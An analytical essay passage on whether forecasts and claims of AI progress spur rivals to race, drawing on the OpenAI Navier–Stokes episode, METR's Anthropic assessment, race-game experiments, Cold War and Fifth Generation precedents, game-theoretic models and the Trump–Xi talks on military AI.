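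OpenAI had been training an unusually strong new model since 28 August. On Tuesday 1 September, its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems. That day they began trying the new model on all the open Millennium problems and a few other important ones. Nearly 100 AI agents (copies of the model working together) solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes. Around 10,000 agents working together found the proof on Saturday 5 September, about 88 hours after the effort began, and another model took 17 more hours to produce a version that a computer could check.

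The rumour was wrong. It concerned Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, who had solved a version of the Euler problem. Their result is important, but it does not solve a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI learned this only after finishing its own proof, when it contacted them to propose a joint announcement.

So an unverified and exaggerated claim about a competitor's progress, which was cheap talk, led a frontier developer to change what it was working on within a day.

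Two points weaken the case. OpenAI also attributes the effort to a sudden improvement in its own model, and a company with such a model would probably have tried it on famous problems before long. Buckmaster also disputes the story, telling Scientific American that OpenAI seemed to have a team on the problem already. He alleged that after hearing of his work with Alpöge, OpenAI narrowed its focus to their approach, in which an outside force acts on the fluid. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) covered the resulting argument over credit. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before Buckmaster and Alpöge made it public.

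The two accounts differ on whether the rumour started OpenAI's work or redirected it. In both, news of a competitor's progress influenced what OpenAI did next. OpenAI admits this, which companies rarely do.

The effort was also cheap by industry standards. The agents produced about 300 billion tokens (the fragments of text in which models write) across all the problems, which would cost $3 million at an illustrative $10 per million tokens. A company will risk that much on a rumour much more readily than it will build a data centre sooner than planned.

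### What Anthropic kept out of METR's report

Anthropic has given some indication of what it thinks could speed up its rivals. Between August and October 2026, the outside evaluator METR spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, examining internal performance data, computing power and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

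Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The report quotes the company's explanation that it was taking out "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk.

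The news that Anthropic was moving twice as fast became public. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), which carried the Associated Press report, put it in the first line of its summary. If Anthropic had mainly feared that rivals would hear about its pace and race harder, it would have worried most about this news. Its stated concern was that the details might show competitors which methods worked.

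Rivals may learn from a disclosure that they are behind, which gives them a reason to hurry, or they may learn a technique, which lets them go faster with the same effort. A forecast can show them that they are behind but rarely gives them a technique, because a claim like "AGI in two to three years" contains nothing an engineer could copy.

The redactions are still ambiguous evidence. Anthropic was two weeks from listing its shares when the report appeared, which gave it other reasons to control what outsiders read. METR also noted that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

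Everyone in these cases worked at an American company or university. No Chinese developer has given a comparable first-hand account of how it reacted to Mythos or to an American executive's forecast. Such an account would be hard to interpret anyway, because a company short of advanced chips might want to speed up but be unable to.

### Falling behind in an experiment

Experiments avoid some of these problems, because researchers can see every choice and know what each player knew. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited participants online and paired them as companies developing a competing technology. In each round, both players simultaneously chose between Safe and Unsafe development.

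Choosing Safe moved a player forward one step, and choosing Unsafe moved them one and a half. Unsafe also immediately earned a player 2.4 if the other chose Safe and 2 if the other chose Unsafe, compared with 1 and 0.6 for choosing Safe. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player further ahead at the end won 100, and tied players split it.

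However, the winner, but not the loser, might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

These rules make a truce fragile. Two players who choose Safe for nine rounds earn 59 each. If one chooses Unsafe once, that player finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize. Even when the maximum chance of a setback is set at 90%, that player's risk is only 10%, and their expected payoff is about 99.

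Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions, and both failed. People did not choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices. The findings in the title come from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people, done after these results were known.

The clearest pattern was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. For a player who was level with their opponent and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were then about 1.8 times as high, which would raise a 40% chance to about 55%.

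The effect of falling behind was weaker than the title implies. When both players had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about a third higher for a player who was one step behind. This difference was barely significant (p = 0.048) in the analysis that controlled for each player's first move, and not significant (p = 0.113) in the analysis that did not. Adding up the paper's coefficients gives a slight effect in the opposite direction for players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, with those who were ahead more inclined to choose Unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that none of these associations shows that one round's move caused the next.

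The experiment supports the idea that people match a competitor's risky behaviour. It is weaker evidence about forecasts, because the players never made any. They saw their opponent's exact position, last move and accumulated risk on the screen, which is closer to trying a rival's released model than to hearing the rival's chief executive on a podcast. A useful follow-up would hide each player's position and let both make claims about it. The theory of cheap talk suggests that players would learn to ignore most of these claims.

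Language models are a poor substitute for human players in this game. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had AI models play it and found that models with similar overall rates of Unsafe choices differed in how they reacted to being ahead or behind. Some could recite the rules but failed to keep track of the score, and changing how the game was presented could change how they played.

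### Are forecasts different from results?

The best evidence that rivals respond to claims comes from the rumour about the Millennium problems, which concerned a supposed result rather than a forecast. No equivalent case shows rivals responding to executives' predictions of AGI. There are good reasons to expect this difference, but they don't prove that forecasts have no effect.

A claimed result gives competitors a specific problem to work on. OpenAI's researchers heard what kind of problem had supposedly been solved, and that AI might now be capable of it, so they could set their agents to work the same day. A forecast like Hassabis's two to three years doesn't give Altman a specific task to assign.

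Competitors also need forecasts less than other listeners do. Hassabis and Amodei, unlike the G20 ministers, have their own models and test results, and colleagues who used to work at OpenAI. A prediction from Altman can surprise them only if OpenAI is well ahead of what they see in their own labs. They will also recognise the commercial motive behind it, as Altman did with Mythos.

A leading developer may also be unable to go much faster. Anthropic, for one, already seemed short of computing power in the third quarter. Companies in that position react to news mainly by moving chips and people between projects, as OpenAI did when it took agents off the other Millennium problems. Such moves could still affect safety if the chips came from research like that of Leike's team at OpenAI.

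Forecasts that reveal a company's plans are the most likely exception. When OpenAI announced its goal of an automated researcher by March 2028, competitors learned where it intended to put its best people. A rival that feared being second to automate AI research might have shifted its own effort in response. But Anthropic was already using AI to write much of its code when OpenAI made the announcement, so a similar programme at Anthropic would not show that the announcement caused it.

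The lack of documented cases is weak evidence, because companies usually keep their reasons for changing research plans private. OpenAI published its timeline for the Navier–Stokes work during a dispute over credit, which gave it a motive to explain when and why it had started. Without that dispute, outsiders might have seen two groups solving similar problems in the same week and assumed it was a coincidence. Cases where a claim deters a rival are even harder to detect, because a company that drops a project has no reason to announce it.

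Ding suggests comparing the date of a rival's response with the rival's existing schedules for computing power and releases. Outsiders can't see those schedules, but evaluators inside a company might. If they recorded planned training dates before a competitor's announcement and checked them again afterwards, they could tell whether the company had sped up or had only published what it was already about to do.

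## Do governments' own forecasts push other states to race?

Government intelligence agencies estimate what rivals will soon be able to build, and ministries announce what their own countries plan to build. Two cases from before the current AI boom show how other states react to such claims. Both are old enough that historians know what was true and how much the alarmed side spent.

### The missile gap

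In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to the United States. In August 1958 American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 by 1961 or 1962. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged American fears by boasting in November 1959 that a single factory had produced 250 missiles with hydrogen warheads in a year. John F. Kennedy ran for president in 1960 warning of a "missile gap".

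President Eisenhower doubted that the missile gap existed. U-2 spy planes had found no large missile force, but they had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, and he could not cite secret flights in public. After satellite photographs settled the question, the agencies cut their estimate in September 1961 to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was probably four, and the United States had several times as many.

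By then Kennedy was in office and increasing defence spending. In July 1961 he said he had added $6 billion to the defence budget since January, though much of this paid for conventional forces during the Berlin crisis. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 submarines carrying Polaris missiles. Khrushchev put shorter-range missiles in Cuba in 1962, partly to make up for his shortage of long-range ones. After he had to withdraw them, the Soviet Union built a force of more than 1,500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1970s.

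The false estimate explains only part of this. Eisenhower had approved Atlas, Polaris and Minuteman before August 1958, and anyone with a radio could confirm that Sputnik was in orbit. The inflated numbers probably did more to enlarge the American force than to bring it about, since few politicians wanted to argue for fewer missiles than the Soviets were supposed to have. Khrushchev meant his unbacked boast to deter the United States, but it contributed to the American effort to catch up.

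### The Fifth Generation

In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry presented a ten-year plan for a "fifth generation" of computers at a conference in Tokyo. The machines were meant to reason logically, understand speech and translate between languages with 90% accuracy. A research institute opened in April 1982. At the time, Japanese companies were taking the memory chip market from American ones, so foreign visitors had reason to take the plan seriously.

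A British delegation attended the conference, and its report led to the Alvey Programme of 1983, a five-year research effort in computing. American computer and chip companies set up a joint laboratory, MCC, led by a retired admiral, and Congress relaxed antitrust law in 1984 to make such ventures easier. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began its Strategic Computing programme in 1983, whose projects included a self-driving military vehicle and an assistant for fighter pilots.

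| | Missile gap | Fifth Generation |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Up to 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962 | Japanese computers that reason, converse and translate by the early 1990s |
| Truth | Probably four in September 1961 | Working parallel computers, but none that did what the ministry had promised |
| What the forecast's subject spent | Little on long-range missiles until the 1960s | About ¥54 billion ($400 million) |
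| What rivals spent | 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 Polaris submarines | About $1 billion by DARPA; £350 million in Britain, £200 million of it public |

The British programme is a clearer example than DARPA's of a forecast moving a government, because British officials responded to Japan's plan before Japan had built anything. DARPA had its own reasons to want a large computing programme, and Japan's plan gave it a persuasive argument to use in Congress. In both countries, researchers who already wanted money could cite a foreign deadline.

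### China's 2017 plan in American hands

China's State Council published its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* in July 2017. It is mostly a set of industrial targets.

| Year | Goal for China's standing | Core AI industry, yearly output |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Level with the most advanced countries overall | More than 150 billion yuan |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies and applications | More than 400 billion yuan |
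| 2030 | The world's primary centre of AI innovation | More than 1 trillion yuan |

The Chinese phrase in the last row has no article and could also mean "a major centre". American speakers tended to take the strongest reading. In November 2017 Eric Schmidt, who chaired both Google's parent company and a Pentagon advisory board, told a conference in Washington that China would catch up by 2020, be better than the United States by 2025 and "dominate the industries of AI" by 2030. He presented a goal as a prediction and extended "some technologies" to all of them.

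Schmidt went on to chair the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created in 2018. In its final report in March 2021, the commission warned that China could overtake the United States as the world's AI leader within a decade, and recommended raising federal spending on non-defence AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026. Annual spending stayed at a few billion dollars, so the plan affected American officials' rhetoric much more than their funding of research.

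The Chinese planners were themselves reacting to other countries, so China and the United States could each justify a plan by pointing to the other's. The planners described AI as a new focus of international competition and noted that the major developed countries already had strategies for it. The Obama White House had published AI reports in October 2016, seven months after DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go.

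China met at least its industrial target two years early. In 2023, officials estimated the core AI industry at 500 billion yuan, although they also decide what counts as core.

### A Manhattan Project for AGI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025). Critics objected that the commission had shown that China was investing heavily in AI, but not that it had a programme devoted to AGI.

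The comparison is also awkward because the scientists of the original Manhattan Project feared a German atomic bomb, but Germany had scaled back its effort in 1942. The American project continued after Allied investigators established this in late 1944.

Congress did not create the AGI programme. The closest equivalent is the Genesis Mission, which Trump ordered in November 2025 and likened to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. It connects government laboratories' data and supercomputers for scientific research, and AGI is not its stated goal.

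The language of racing spread more easily than the funding. The White House put "Winning the Race" in the title of its July 2025 AI Action Plan and called it "imperative that the United States and its allies win". In *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, Singh (2026) found the phrase "the AI arms race" in a January 2026 memorandum from the Secretary of Defense, in a passage about making software components easy to replace. Singh objects that the memo assumes a race without arguing for one, although nobody outside the AI companies can measure who is ahead.

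#### How China took it

Three days after the Action Plan, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation and warned against AI becoming an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. In August 2025 the State Council issued its "AI Plus" policy, which sets targets for how widely people and businesses use AI. No Chinese counterpart to the proposed Manhattan Project is publicly known, though a secret one could exist.

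China has responded more visibly to American actions. In May 2024, 19 months after Washington restricted China's access to advanced chips, Beijing set up a third state fund for its chip industry, worth 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). The two earlier funds predate the restrictions, so China would probably have spent some money on the industry anyway.

Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, writes that Beijing dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering" and saw calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back. She also reports that Eric Xu, a chairman of the Chinese technology company Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks Americans were debating, and she quotes a remark that Chinese model makers "may need to speed up their pace". People in Beijing can therefore take an American warning as a trick or as evidence that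 America is ahead, and neither reading gives them a reason to slow down.

### Is talk of a race dangerous in itself?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of an AI race is risky even if nobody is racing. Thinking in terms of winners and losers makes it harder to discuss safety and how to share AI's benefits fairly. Such talk may also start a race, because a government that hears a rival vow to win has reason to hurry. In a real race, competitors would cut corners on safety and might end up in conflict, and the winner might hold dangerous power. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted governments to present AI as a shared priority instead.

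Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify four assumptions behind the case for racing: AGI is feasible soon, it would let its owner dominate everyone else, national security depends on who gets it first, and some other country is racing or will race. The first and last are forecasts. They doubt that another country is racing or will race, and add that a country influences its rival's choice by racing, so it cannot treat that choice as fixed.

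The usual reply is that states are competing whether or not anyone calls it a race. China's planners wrote about international competition before any American commission recommended a race to AGI. The United States restricts chips because they have military uses, and it would still have that reason if no one spoke of a race. A government that dropped the word "race" while a rival kept building AI would gain nothing and might prepare too little.

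This reply is right about rivalry but doesn't answer most of Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument. The Soviet Union and the United States were rivals in 1958, but an estimate of 500 Soviet missiles still led to worse decisions than an estimate of four would have. The accuracy of a claim about a rival's speed is what matters, and belief in the missile gap lasted for years because the people who could check it couldn't speak about it.

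There is little evidence that rhetoric alone speeds up AI programmes. In the decade when American officials talked most about China's AI plan, the big increases in AI spending came from private companies competing for customers.

### When acceleration pays

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, has a model that helps show where a forecast could matter. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to get AGI receives *A*, and the other receives a smaller benefit, *B*. At equal speeds, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If at least one accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the harm from accidents, misuse and war.

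A country that accelerates while its rival holds steady gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. With the table's invented numbers (*A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 30%), the gain is 0.2 × 80 = 16.

| Shared cost | Our choice | Our payoff if the rival keeps a steady pace | Our payoff if the rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Steady | 60 | 34 |
| 10 | Accelerate | 66 | 50 |
| 25 | Steady | 60 | 19 |
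| 25 | Accelerate | 51 | 35 |

When the cost is 10, each country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does. Both therefore accelerate and get 50 each, although each would get 60 if both kept a steady pace. This is the prisoner's dilemma of the report's title. When the cost is 25, a country does best to copy its rival. If both expect restraint, they get 60 each, and if both expect a race, they get 35 each.

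In the dilemma, a government's best choice doesn't depend on what it believes about its rival, but with the higher cost it does. Accelerating then gains 16 if the rival accelerates and loses 9 if it doesn't, so it is the better choice once the chance that the rival accelerates exceeds 9/25, or 36%. An official report that raised Washington's estimate of that chance from 25% to 40% would make accelerating the best policy, even if nothing in China had changed.

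The expected arrival date of AGI also affects whether countries race. In a second version of the model, the countries choose a pace and keep it, earning something each year until AGI arrives. Suppose the shared cost is 10, so that racing against a steady rival is worth 6 when AGI arrives, and that steady work earns 1 more than a crash programme in each year without AGI. If the yearly chance of AGI is 10%, racing gains 0.6 a year on average and forgoes 0.9, so a steady pace is stable. At 20%, racing gains 1.2 and forgoes 0.8, so a steady pace is no longer stable. In this example, shortening the expected wait from ten years to five is enough to start a race.

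If the shared cost is 25, the same forecast has the opposite effect, because racing is then worth −9 and a nearer date makes that loss more likely each year. A short timeline should push governments towards racing if they think the prize outweighs the danger, and towards restraint if they think the opposite. This may be why Amodei can use his early dates to argue for both chip controls and slower development.

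Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information and see the same risks and rewards, so the model leaves out lying and bluffing. They also assume that AGI is certain to come. Despite these limits, their main policy conclusion holds up reasonably well. In every version of the model, a country that expects its rival to accelerate wants to accelerate too, so restraint requires some way for each side to see what the other is doing.

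### What would make a claim of restraint believable?

A government that wants to calm its rivals has to convince them of how it will behave in the future. Patell and Guest examine the four types of costly signal in the hardest case, where the United States might gain enough power from AI to threaten other countries' survival. A signal helps only if a government that planned to abuse that power would refuse to send it.

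| Signal | Possible American version | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | A public vow to respect other countries' sovereignty, and a law requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike | Other countries may be too weak to punish a breach by then |
| Sunk costs | A large one-off effort to make AI systems refuse to help attack another country's sovereignty | An aggressive government would pay too |
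| Installment costs | Paying for that work every year | The same |
| Reducible costs | Valuable assets in a third party's hands, forfeited on a breach | The assets may be worth less than the gain from breaking the promise |

Sunk and installment costs don't work as reassurance. Mobilising troops can show resolve because a bluffer would rather save the money. But an aggressive state on its way to dominance has more to gain than a peaceful one from preventing an attack in the meantime, so it will pay at least as readily for a reassuring signal. The payment also gives it no reason to behave peacefully later, because the money is gone whatever it does.

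Reducible costs, such as a deposit that a state loses if it breaks a promise, do give the state a reason to keep its word. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. The chips could stay abroad indefinitely, so nobody would have to decide when to return the deposit. But it is unclear how large a deposit would be enough, since AI might make today's fortunes look trivial, and a very powerful America might take the chips back by force. Patell and Guest admit that Washington is very unlikely to agree to anything like this now.

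Some signals of restraint can also backfire because rivals may read them as forecasts. If the Pentagon rewrote its directive on autonomous weapons to rule out AI-enabled first strikes, rivals might infer that it had discovered something and speed up their own work.

Ordinary diplomacy is cheap talk on this account, but Patell and Guest still find uses for it. Repeated meetings give each side new evidence about whether the other's aims have changed, and a place to negotiate the costlier steps.

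### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before the end of November. In Beijing in May, they agreed on a relationship of "strategic stability", which the two governments define differently, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. In September they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). They discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November, but accounts of the discussion differed.

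| Source | Account of what was said about AI |
|---|---|
| Trump | Some "joint guardrails" are needed |
| Scott Bessent, US Treasury Secretary | Humans should take part in any military decision that AI makes, and AI should not act alone in major military actions |
| Xinhua, China's state news agency | The two countries should coordinate on AI safety risks and keep AI under human control |

Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports Trump's remark, which he did not elaborate on. Bessent gave his version on television the next day, and its scope varied within one answer from "any military decisions" to "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) does not mention military decisions. It reports Xi saying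 that the countries should ensure human control, but does not mention Trump agreeing. Neither government has explained how a military pledge would work, as Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

No joint text records the pledge, so it barely constrains either government. Xi has said nothing in public that he would have to retract, and Trump could say that Bessent had described it loosely. By contrast, when Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments included the agreement in their published accounts.

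The other signals are nearly absent too. Neither side gave anything up or put anything at risk in Shenzhen. The incident channel from September would be a small installment cost if both countries kept it staffed. But three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Those curbs cost American companies sales, so Chinese officials have good reason to give them more weight than a television interview.

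The pledge may hold anyway, because it requires little. Most commanders want to control their own weapons, whatever the other side does. They would be tempted to break the pledge if machines began to fight faster than people could approve each step, and neither side could easily see whether the other had kept a person involved. The pledge also allows a human to order an AI-enabled attack, so it does little about the fear that Patell and Guest describe.

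The agreement does not address the pace of AI development either. Bessent said in the same interview that the two countries' competition for AI supremacy would not affect the agreement and that American companies must keep their lead. He also said China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips. On the day of the talks, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could put the military pledge in writing.

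## Can a forecast come true because people believe it?

The false estimate behind the missile gap helped enlarge the American missile force, and the Soviet Union then built a large force of its own, partly in response. Ten years before the estimate, the sociologist Robert Merton described this pattern in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). He defined such a prophecy as a false belief about a situation that leads people to act in ways that make the belief true. One of his examples was two countries that each think war is inevitable, arm against each other, and so make war more likely.

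Merton's main example was a fictional bank in 1932. The bank is sound, but a rumour spreads that it cannot pay its depositors. No bank keeps everyone's money on hand, so a depositor who expects the others to withdraw does best to withdraw first. Within two days the withdrawals ruin the bank, and whoever started the rumour can cite its failure as proof. Merton contrasted this with Halley's comet, whose orbit does not change when people predict its return. AI progress is partly like the bank because it depends on what people pay for, but, as with the comet's orbit, belief cannot change whether a method works.

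### Ten investors

Much of the investment AI needs makes sense only if others invest too. A chip maker builds a factory if it expects someone to build data centres, and a power company builds a plant for a data centre if it expects the chips to arrive. Lenders want to see both. A researcher who spends years on very large models is betting that somebody will pay for the machines to train them.

Suppose ten investors each decide whether to put 1 into a shared project. Those who invest get back 2 if at least six of the ten invest, and nothing otherwise. Each investor therefore needs at least five of the other nine to invest too. If she thinks each of them will invest with probability 0.4, the chance that enough do is about 27%. She would get back 0.53 on average for her 1, so she keeps her money. If she raises her estimate to 0.6, the chance is about 73% and the average return is 1.47, so she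 invests.

The other nine reason in the same way. If they all start at 0.4, nobody invests and the project fails, as they feared. Now suppose a famous executive announces that the project will succeed, and each investor moves from 0.4 to 0.6. All ten invest and the project succeeds, even though the announcement told them nothing new about the project and changed only what they expected of each other.

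In the theory of cheap talk, listeners discount a forecast from someone who gains by it. That discounting matters less here, because an investor who distrusts the executive may still invest if she expects the other nine to be impressed. His forecast has no effect if she expects them to discount it too. To move people this way, a speaker needs a large audience more than private knowledge.

The forecast cannot make a project succeed if the technology would not work even with enough people paying for it. The table adds a chance of this kind of failure.

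| Probability that each of the others invests | Chance that enough do | Average return if the technology surely works | If it has a 60% chance | If it has a 40% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 27% | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 73% | 1.47 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| 0.8 | 98% | 1.96 | 1.18 | 0.78 |

If the chance of success is 60%, a forecast that raises expectations to 0.6 is no longer enough, but one that raises them to 0.8 is. If the chance is 40%, investors would stay out however confident they were in one another, because each would get back only 0.80 on average even if all ten took part. To bring them in, the executive would also have to mislead them about the technology.

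### Why a public forecast gets too much weight

Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, worked out how much attention sensible people pay to a statement that everyone has heard. In their model, each person wants to act in line with the facts and also in line with what others do. The share of the second concern is *r*. Everyone sees one public estimate of the facts and has one private estimate. If α is the precision of the public estimate and β that of the private one (precision is 1 divided by the variance of the error), the weight on the public estimate is

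α / (α + β(1 − *r*))

When people have no wish to match others, *r* is 0, and they give equal weight to a public and a private estimate that are equally precise. When *r* is 0.5, they give the public estimate two thirds of the weight.

A public forecast gets extra weight when people also try to guess what others think. Suppose an investor's own engineers put AGI ten years away, a famous forecast puts it four years away, and the two are equally accurate. Her best estimate is seven years. The other investors have seen the same forecast, and her best guess of what their engineers told them is seven, so she expects their estimate to be 5.5. She expects them to think that the others' estimate is 4.75. Each further step of this reasoning halves the distance to four, the only number they all share. If she cares equally about being right and about matching the others, she acts as if AGI were six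 years away. If matching the others makes up three quarters of her concern, she acts as if it were 5.2 years away.

An error in the public forecast pushes everyone in this model the same way, even though nobody is gullible, while private errors differ from person to person and partly cancel out. Morris and Shin showed that a more accurate public statement can leave people worse off on average, because they rely on it more than its accuracy justifies.

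Svensson (2006), in a reply also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, agreed that people give public information extra weight but disputed the pessimistic conclusion. He showed that making a public estimate more accurate does harm only if both people care more about matching each other than about being right and the variance of the public estimate's error is more than eight times that of private estimates. He thought this very unlikely for a central bank, which spends far more on studying the economy than any single investor does.

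His objection mostly carries over to honest forecasts about AI. Altman or Hassabis may know little more about 2030 than a well-advised investor, but it would be surprising if they knew eight times less. However, both papers assume that public errors are equally likely in either direction, and executives' dates have tended to be early. Investors can correct for this bias, but if they correct too little, the extra weight they give public forecasts magnifies the error that remains.

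Why people want to match each other also matters. In Morris and Shin's model, guessing what others will do is a contest in which one person's gain is another's loss, so the effort adds nothing for the group. The ten investors, by contrast, need each other. Svensson cites work by George-Marios Angeletos and Alessandro Pavan which found that better public information raises welfare in economies of that type. The same widely heard forecast could help companies planning a power grid and harm traders trying to guess next week's share price.

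### Moore's law

The computer chip industry offers the longest test of these ideas. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then at Fairchild Semiconductor and later a co-founder of Intel, noticed that the number of components manufacturers could most cheaply fit on a chip was doubling every year. He predicted that the doubling would continue for ten years and bring the number to 65,000 by 1975, which proved about right. In 1975 he changed the forecast to a doubling every two years, which reduced the predicted growth over a decade from about 1,000-fold to 32-fold.

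Moore's 1965 forecast probably did little to cause the growth of the following decade. Moore later said that even in 1975 he didn't think anybody was planning a business around his numbers. He also had inside knowledge, since one of the points on his 1965 graph was a product that Fairchild had not yet released.

In later decades the forecast also helped companies coordinate. Intel could keep to the schedule only if other companies developed the materials and machines it needed. According to *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), Moore and his closest associates therefore promoted the law heavily across the industry and established national and international technology roadmaps. The roadmaps set out what each future generation of chips would require and when, and flagged the requirements that nobody yet knew how to meet. A company that made lithography machines, which print circuits onto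 silicon, could start on a new one years before any customer had a chip to make with it, because it could expect the suppliers of everything else to be ready at about the same time.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, treat this as a case of a forecast doing useful work as a shared target. They quote Moore's own description of his law as "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew that it would fall behind if it left the curve. (Moore was also selling something. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* presents the law as a tool that he designed partly to sell chips and beat competitors, which is a less casual story than the one he told himself.)

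Moore's law only partly fits Merton's idea of a self-fulfilling prophecy, because Moore's belief was never plainly false. The Economist's *Double, double, toil and trouble* gives 2,300 transistors for Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, and more than 5 billion for a chip Intel launched in 2014. That is about 21 doublings in 43 years, or one every two years. The Economist attributes the long run largely to the unusual physical fact that a smaller transistor is also faster and uses less power. Each step therefore paid for itself if the suppliers were ready at the same time. The roadmaps coordinated that timing for companies that already had good reason to continue.

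Physical limits got in the way several times. In his 1975 forecast, Moore assumed that a new type of memory chip would let clever circuit design keep helping until about 1980. That type failed because natural background radiation disturbed it, and the slowdown he had predicted began almost immediately. In the mid-2000s, shrinking transistors stopped saving enough power, and manufacturers largely stopped increasing chip speeds, although they could still fit more transistors on each chip.

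Cost was also an obstacle, because each generation needed a more expensive factory. By 2020 only TSMC, Samsung and Intel were still trying to make the most advanced chips. In February 2016 *The chips are down for Moore's law*, an article in *Nature*, reported that the industry would soon stop pursuing the law. By then the whole industry had shared a forecast and a plan for more than 20 years, but these could not sustain the pace once the next step became too hard and too expensive.

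Shared expectations also misled some companies. Many engineers expected the standard method of lithography to stop working by the mid-1980s, so some firms developed costly replacements. Improvements kept the old method in use for decades longer.

Moore's law also looks more accurate in hindsight than it was, because people kept changing it. Popular versions give a doubling time of one year, 18 months or two years. For memory chips between the late 1970s and the mid-1990s, the measured doubling time was about 26 months. The industry's progress shaped the forecast at least as much as the reverse. Something similar has happened to AGI as its definitions have shifted.

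### Does belief in AGI pay for AGI?

Sarma and colleagues think optimistic AI forecasts bring in money and talent, which may speed up development, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment and slow it down. They also think forecasters and AI companies are likely to make similar errors because they share social circles and incentives. This makes things worse for the investor in Morris and Shin's model, because her own engineers' estimate may come from the same conversations as the famous forecast.

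The industry's spending is questionable evidence for its forecasts. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta were investing more than $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure by 2025. Companies are unlikely to spend that much on a whim, but the spending may not be independent confirmation that powerful AI is near, because the companies that invest the most are often the ones that make the boldest predictions. The spending and the predictions therefore reinforce each other.

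The report also gives two explanations for the spending that do not require belief in AGI, namely that these companies had few comparably attractive uses for their cash and that they feared falling behind. A company that gives AGI by 2030 only a 5% chance, but would lose $2 trillion in value if a rival got there alone, could justify spending up to $100 billion to prevent that. A forecast can therefore attract investment from people who think it is probably wrong. Sarma and colleagues offer this as reasoning and do not measure how much spending each explanation accounts for.

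#### "Deep hype"

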